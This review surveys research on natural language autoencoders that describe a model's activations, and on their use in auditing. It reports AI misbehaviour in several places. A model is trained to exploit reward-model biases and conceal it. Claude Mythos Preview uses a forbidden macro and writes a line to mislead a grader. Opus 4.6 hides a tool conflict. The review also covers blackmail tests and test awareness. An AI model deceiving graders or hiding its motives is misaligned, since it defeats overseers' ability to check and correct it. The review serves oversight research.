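In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But a verbalizer that recovered the problem and guessed the answer could have made up these steps itself. Doing so would be easier when the answer was correct, which would also produce the table's difference between correct and wrong answers.

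Hu and Greenblatt tested whether reconstruction could rule this out by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements, without access to the activations. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real description did, but the best of ten matched it. Choosing the best of ten uses the activation, which somewhat favours the imitations, but the choice adds only a little information. A real description of the model's steps ought to have had a much larger advantage.

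The autoencoders were also too imprecise to track small differences between problems. Hu and Greenblatt varied the price of a can of soup in a single problem, and always guessing the variants' average activation gave a smaller error than any of the three autoencoders did. An autoencoder can do this badly and still have a high FVE on ordinary text, because activations vary more there. For example, an error of 0.15 gives an FVE of 0.70 if the spread is 0.50, but −0.50 if the spread is 0.10. Gemma's descriptions still clearly changed with the price, but Qwen's seemed not to.

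Hu and Greenblatt tested explanations of Gemma's wrong answers by correcting them. In one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). It answered 561, and according to the description, it was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, which is 561. After Hu and Greenblatt edited this mistake out of the description and steered the model with the difference, Gemma gave the correct answer, 6.

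A control weakens this evidence. Across 65 promising problems, editing the description and steering corrected 11 answers, while steering with the vector from another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to have worked about equally well. Claude Opus also guessed the Carmichael mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

The verbalizers may not be the only cause of the poor results. Gemma may do little step-by-step reasoning on these problems, or may determine its answer only after the layer that the verbalizer reads. Linear probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80 percent of the time at the last layer, but at the verbalizer's layer they did no better than always guessing "1".

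### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. Developers choose some content in advance, such as which of 64 words have appeared recently, and attach simple linear predictors of that content to an internal layer. The target model then trains to minimise

L_text + wL_content,

where L_text is the usual error in predicting text, L_content is the error of the added predictors and w sets their weight. This encourages the model to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto tested the result with newly trained probes, because the original predictors might have adapted to the model in ways that would not help anyone else.

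In the template texts, new verbalizers trained on RECAP models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Dingeto also applied the method to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The table shows how well the probes tell true claims from false ones, measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (guessing gives 0.5).

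| Result on Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stated words that were true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Share of words present that the verbalizer stated | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| AUC of a probe checking the claims | 0.823 | 0.965 |
| The same after edits designed to fool the reconstruction score | 0.508 | 0.952 |

The edits in the last row replaced a true word with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. They avoided about 87 percent of the penalty that a false word normally incurs. The probe could still detect them on the RECAP model because it read the activation, which the edits could not change.

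The verbalizer's text improved much less than the probes did. More than half of the stated words were still false, and reconstruction continued to rely on false wording. An inspector would do better to consult the probe and treat the text as a list of claims to check.

With 64 chosen words, RECAP raised the model's prediction error by 0.010 nats, or about 1 percent in perplexity, which was within the noise. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The benefit did not extend to words outside the chosen set, and it faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the developers kept the predictors in place. RECAP shows only what the model stores. Replacing the relevant activations barely changed Pythia's behaviour, so a correct claim about them might explain nothing about its output.

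Dingeto tried two obvious fixes, and both failed. Training the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions erased information that probes had been able to read. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction led it to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised the score without increasing how many of its individual claims affected reconstruction.

### Modelling every activation that fits the text

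In September 2026 Lek and colleagues proposed Flow-NLA, which changes the reward. Ordinary training asks the reconstructor for one best guess, and some useful information can't improve that guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The text "horizontal" rules out half of these, but the two that remain still average to zero. For activations and guesses of length 1, the smallest possible average squared error is

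2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the text. It is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the text along with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = ah + bε,

where h is the activation, ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to work out which part of x is noise. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), a and b are equal, and x happens to be (0.5, 0.5). Without the text, right and up are equally likely, and the best estimate of h has a squared error of about 0.58. The word "horizontal" excludes up and reduces the error to about 0.15. The verbalizer's reward adds up such improvements over many noise levels, so it reflects the whole range of activations that fit a text instead of only their mean.

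Lek and colleagues trained Flow-NLA on the same three models as their ordinary autoencoders. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary autoencoder's result first and Flow-NLA's second.

| Target model | Questions about the source answered correctly | Score for predicting whether the model answers, refuses or asks for clarification | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
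|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% → 80.3% | 74.9 → 72.9 | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% → 83.8% | 82.4 → 84.8 | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% → 78.4% | 73.6 → 69.6 | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept the explanations about as informative as before and reduced false claims by 9 to 17 percentage points, but most claims were still unsupported. Predictions of behaviour became less accurate for two of the three models. The comparison relied on automated judges, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the results.

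The new reward does not directly favour truth. The bank's false code book would still receive the maximum reward, because "Income too low" leaves only one activation possible. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording, so it is still unclear why the reward reduced false claims.

### Paying for accurate claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, from November 2026, rewards accuracy explicitly. After 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, training continued for 50 rounds with an extra term in the reward:

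β(s − 5)/4.

Here s is the score from 1 to 9 that Claude Opus 4.8 gives an explanation for accuracy. Setting β = 0.0213 makes the term account for about half of the variation in the reward. The judge checks claims about the text against the text itself, and claims about what comes next against four model-written continuations.

This short phase made claims about the input substantially more accurate. The only clear loss on other tests was that explanations less often mentioned concepts that researchers had added to the activations.

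Applying the extra reward throughout training worked less well, because the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One source passage described an event of the Korean Language Program at Cornell. The ordinary verbalizer invented connections to UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one given the extra reward throughout training described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. That description is true but would fit many other passages. When the extra reward was applied for only 50 rounds, the judge's vagueness rating rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

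The instructions to the judge also limit what this remedy can fix. A claim that the judge cannot check, such as one about the model's inner state, does not affect the score. The verbalizer therefore learns to describe the passage more accurately, but it gets no direct feedback on claims about the model's own processing, which readers cannot check against the passage either.

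## Whether text explanations help people and auditors (2020–2026)

An explanation that contains false claims can still be useful if it helps someone do a task better. Researchers measure this by comparing performance with and without the explanation, and ideally also with a simpler tool.

### Predicting a model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used counterfactual simulation to test models' explanations of their own answers. The observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question, once with the explanation of its first answer and once without. The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

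NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the observer's accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, they remove a third of the errors, and the NSG is 0.33. A negative score means that the explanations misled the observer.

The result depends on how the researchers alter the question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2024, not the group that built ProtoPNet), in which language models wrote the altered questions. In one example, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

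The 2026 study instead took most of its questions from real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, employees and bank customers. It paired records that differed in at most two features. An observer who believed the bank's false letter about low income would predict the wrong decision if only the income or only the postcode changed, but the right one if both changed.

The study tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Explanations from every model raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 0.11 to 0.37. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

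Explanations misled all five observers in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9 percent for the proprietary models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although a reader who accepted its stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight.

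The study also looked for features that models had trouble explaining. When models predicted a person's income, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all the observers if the person's education changed between the two records. Changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. The study concludes that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features, rather than hiding social bias. But this test could miss a bias as small as the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals, because knowing about it would help an observer predict only a few more decisions correctly.

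Randomness in a model's answers also limits the score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. If a model answers "yes" 80 percent of the time, an observer can't expect to predict more than 80 percent of its answers, even with a perfect explanation. The 18 models answered each question only once, so some of the observers' errors may reflect random variation rather than bad explanations. The position paper also cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate, which could offset some of the benefit.

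### What this means for human readers

Because all five observers were language models, these gains don't show how much a person would benefit. People may skim an explanation, or trust it because it sounds sensible. Hase and Bansal found few clear gains when they tested people in 2020, but none of those explanations used free prose. People might do better with the newer ones, but this would need to be tested with human readers.

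Trust can also increase without any gain in understanding, as Lakkaraju and Bastani found with their misleading rules for a bail classifier. A study of reliance therefore has to record separately what people do when the model is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer would be right on 75 alone. If a fluent explanation persuades the officer to accept every answer, it looks helpful because average accuracy rises to 80 percent, but the officer no longer catches any of the model's 20 mistakes.

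### A model with a hidden motive

Auditors often don't know in advance which behaviour to predict. To test whether natural language autoencoders help with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. An earlier project had trained this model in two stages. The first stage used invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

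The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Listing the habits was not enough. The auditor could talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. Both autoencoders were trained on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents.

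| Training data the auditor could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Won 12 to 15 percent of runs with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent without it |
| All stages | The natural language autoencoder raised the win rate, but the sparse autoencoder did not |
| Only the first stage, which contained the Oxford documents | Search alone worked well, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing |

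In a typical audit that succeeded without training data, the auditor asked for a recipe, the model added chocolate, and the autoencoder's explanations described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In an earlier experiment, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that such tools may partly be a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Their sparse autoencoder, which was trained on generic text, missed this motive, but that does not show that sparse autoencoders can never reveal one.

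Searching the training data worked best when the auditor had only the first-stage data. It often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the explanations were almost a distraction in this case. When the auditor had data from all stages, it assumed that the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The autoencoder was therefore most valuable to an auditor who couldn't see the training data or looked in the wrong part of it.

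The verbalizer had started as a copy of the target model, so its weights also contained information about the Oxford paper. It could have named the paper using those weights rather than the activation, a problem that the tests with invented biographies had exposed in earlier verbalizers. This matters less here, because the target had learned the same information. It would matter more to an auditor who wanted to know whether the motive influenced a particular reply.

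The choice of layer also affected the results. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

Even with the natural language autoencoder, the auditor failed in at least 85 percent of runs when it had no training data. If each run succeeds independently 13 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 percent, compared with about 26 percent at a success rate of 3 percent. But someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found.

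The win rates partly depend on how the researchers defined a win. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules adapted from an earlier study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added credit for evidence from the model's internals, then adjusted the rules until the grades matched their own judgments of 22 reports. The added credit corrected a gap in the rules, but it also made it easier to win with tools that read internals. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

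### Unexpected replies in Russian

The strongest case for using these explanations comes from a real fault. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. They suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

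They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations of five transcripts, each with a different unexpected language. The explanations persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was naming languages at random.

Because these mentions often came before any plausible clue in the text, the researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later confirmed this by finding such examples. A model trained on them could learn to look for faint signs of a user's original language and answer in it. Retraining without these examples would show how much of the behaviour they caused.

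The explanations helped even though they never mentioned translated prompts. They indicated that the model represented a language too early, and the researchers worked out what kind of data could cause this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask an activation oracle a question that led to the same observation.

They also used explanations to investigate why Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as an answer although its own written calculations gave 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, so here the explanations helped them follow up an existing idea.

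### Suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. One Anthropic test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But an explanation of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

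To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 randomly chosen tokens in each of the model's responses. A grading model checked whether each explanation referred to a test, as in "this is a safety evaluation context," rather than just describing a question's format. One explanation that referred to a test was enough to flag the whole transcript. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

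By this measure, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness in each of 10 evaluations, out of 16 tested. In seven of those ten, the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

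The model's actual belief can't be observed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction in three situations:

- **Tests and real use.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than on real use. It flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed a vector from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing and a similar prompt that did not. On six evaluations, adding this vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
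- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the user prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on all 11, though some of the differences could be noise.

These results show that the explanations respond to something related to testing, but each check has a weakness. The steering vector changes the activations that the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer might report the added concept whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. The realistic prompts contain fewer signs of a test, so the verbalizer could be inferring a test from traces of the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer is less able to make such inferences because it receives only one activation at a time.

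They also warn that the percentages are not calibrated, so a rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time. The number of tokens alone can change the rate. If mentions of testing occurred independently, a rate of 16 percent with 50 tokens would become 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50 percent, with 200 tokens. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing evaluations than to estimating how often the model suspects a test.

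The measure can also fail to detect awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion. The 50 tokens often included none of the short passage where the model did so, and even explanations for tokens next to that passage did not mention testing.

Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take fewer resources, but the model could then combine clues it had not put together earlier, or answer dishonestly. Like autoencoders, linear probes avoid both problems, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that only autoencoders are suitable.

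### Recovering what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set of activations from the other and have a verbalizer describe the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October 2026, first tested whether explanations reflect the adding and subtracting of activations. For example, subtracting the activation for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to "queen". At the most informative token, explanations of these combinations named the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never named the subtracted word.

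The study then examined 20 versions of each of four open models, each version fine-tuned by other researchers to conceal a secret word. The clearest signs of the word often came from the fixed text before the user's message, so an auditor could look for a secret without thinking of a good question or having the fine-tuned model write anything. The study counted a success if any of four explanations contained the word, but a real auditor would also have to pick the word out of the text. As a control, the study checked how often explanations named the secret words of other versions. This was rare for most words, but the verbalizer mentioned "book" for all the versions and, to a lesser extent, "song".

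Further training helped Qwen2.5-7B considerably more than Gemma-3-12B. The researchers added a bonus to the usual reconstruction reward whenever an explanation of a difference named the right word. They trained on six secret words and tested on seven others. The share of explanations that named the test word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma. Qwen's mentions of other versions' secret words mostly stayed below 2 percent. Its explanations also became less likely to mention hints or concealment, so an auditor would see the secret word more often but have less indication that it was a secret.

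The study also tried to identify models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice in one area. A language model acting as auditor read each tool's output and wrote a hypothesis, which was graded from 1 to 5. The auditor without internal tools could instead send the models up to five prompts. The Activation Difference Lens combines several methods, including Patchscopes and steering.

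| Tool | Risky finance | Bad medical advice | Extreme sports | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Prompts only | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder did better than prompts alone but worse on average than the other two tools. Its explanations usually opened with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned the area of bad advice only in passing, if at all. The auditor treated the repeated labels as the main finding, so it overlooked relevant information that some of the explanations contained.

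This approach also needs the fine-tuned model to stay similar to the original. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a version of the model that had been trained much further on code.

Descriptions of individual neurons can help with the same task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using automated descriptions, the passages that most activated each neuron and each neuron's effects on the output. Comparing these neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the study combined several kinds of evidence, it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed.

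### From investigations to monitors

In May 2026 Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A monitor has to check many transcripts, whereas an investigator can spend hours on a single strange one. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. The test-awareness measure used about 25,000 tokens per transcript by sampling only 50 activations.

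*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. But the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey explains that such monitors are becoming more urgent because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

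False alarms are a particular problem at this scale. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would raise 10,089 alarms, fewer than 1 percent of them real. The monitor could still help in choosing what to examine next, but someone would have to pay for checking the alarms.

### Following up a lead

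Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses and then testing them with other methods. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features affect an output, and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed the tool's answer.

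The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer that conflicted with the tool. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supported the account of the arithmetic but did not settle whether the model intended to deceive.

Claims about motives are often harder to check. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and its script included the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone can confirm both by reading the script. According to the explanations, the model also regarded the line as a way to mislead a grader. The script makes this plausible, but a reader could have guessed the same motive without seeing the activations.

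The value of a lead depends on how often such leads are right and how much work each check takes. If a fraction p of leads is correct, an auditor needs 1/p checks on average to find a correct one. In Opus 4.6's explanations, 64 percent of claims about themes and 24 percent of claims about details were true, so an auditor would need about 1.6 checks to find a true claim about a theme and 4.2 to find one about a detail. But those rates apply to claims about the input, which are easy to verify. Nobody knows the rate for claims about the model's processing, and testing one can require an attribution graph or access to the training data.

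A false explanation can still be worth testing if the test could lead to the real rule. If the bank's letter had wrongly given flood risk in the district as the reason for the refusal, the inspector might have changed the address and discovered that the decision depended on the postcode. The letter gave low income as the reason, and doubling the income would rule that out without suggesting the postcode.

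To be useful, explanations also have to produce better leads than simpler methods do. A language model can suggest causes just from reading the transcript, as Claude Opus did with Gemma's Carmichael mistake. In the hidden-motive audit, a keyword search of the right documents was enough.

An auditor also can't rule out a problem just because the explanations don't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may hold information that it can't put into words. For example, they say, a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the model's activations.
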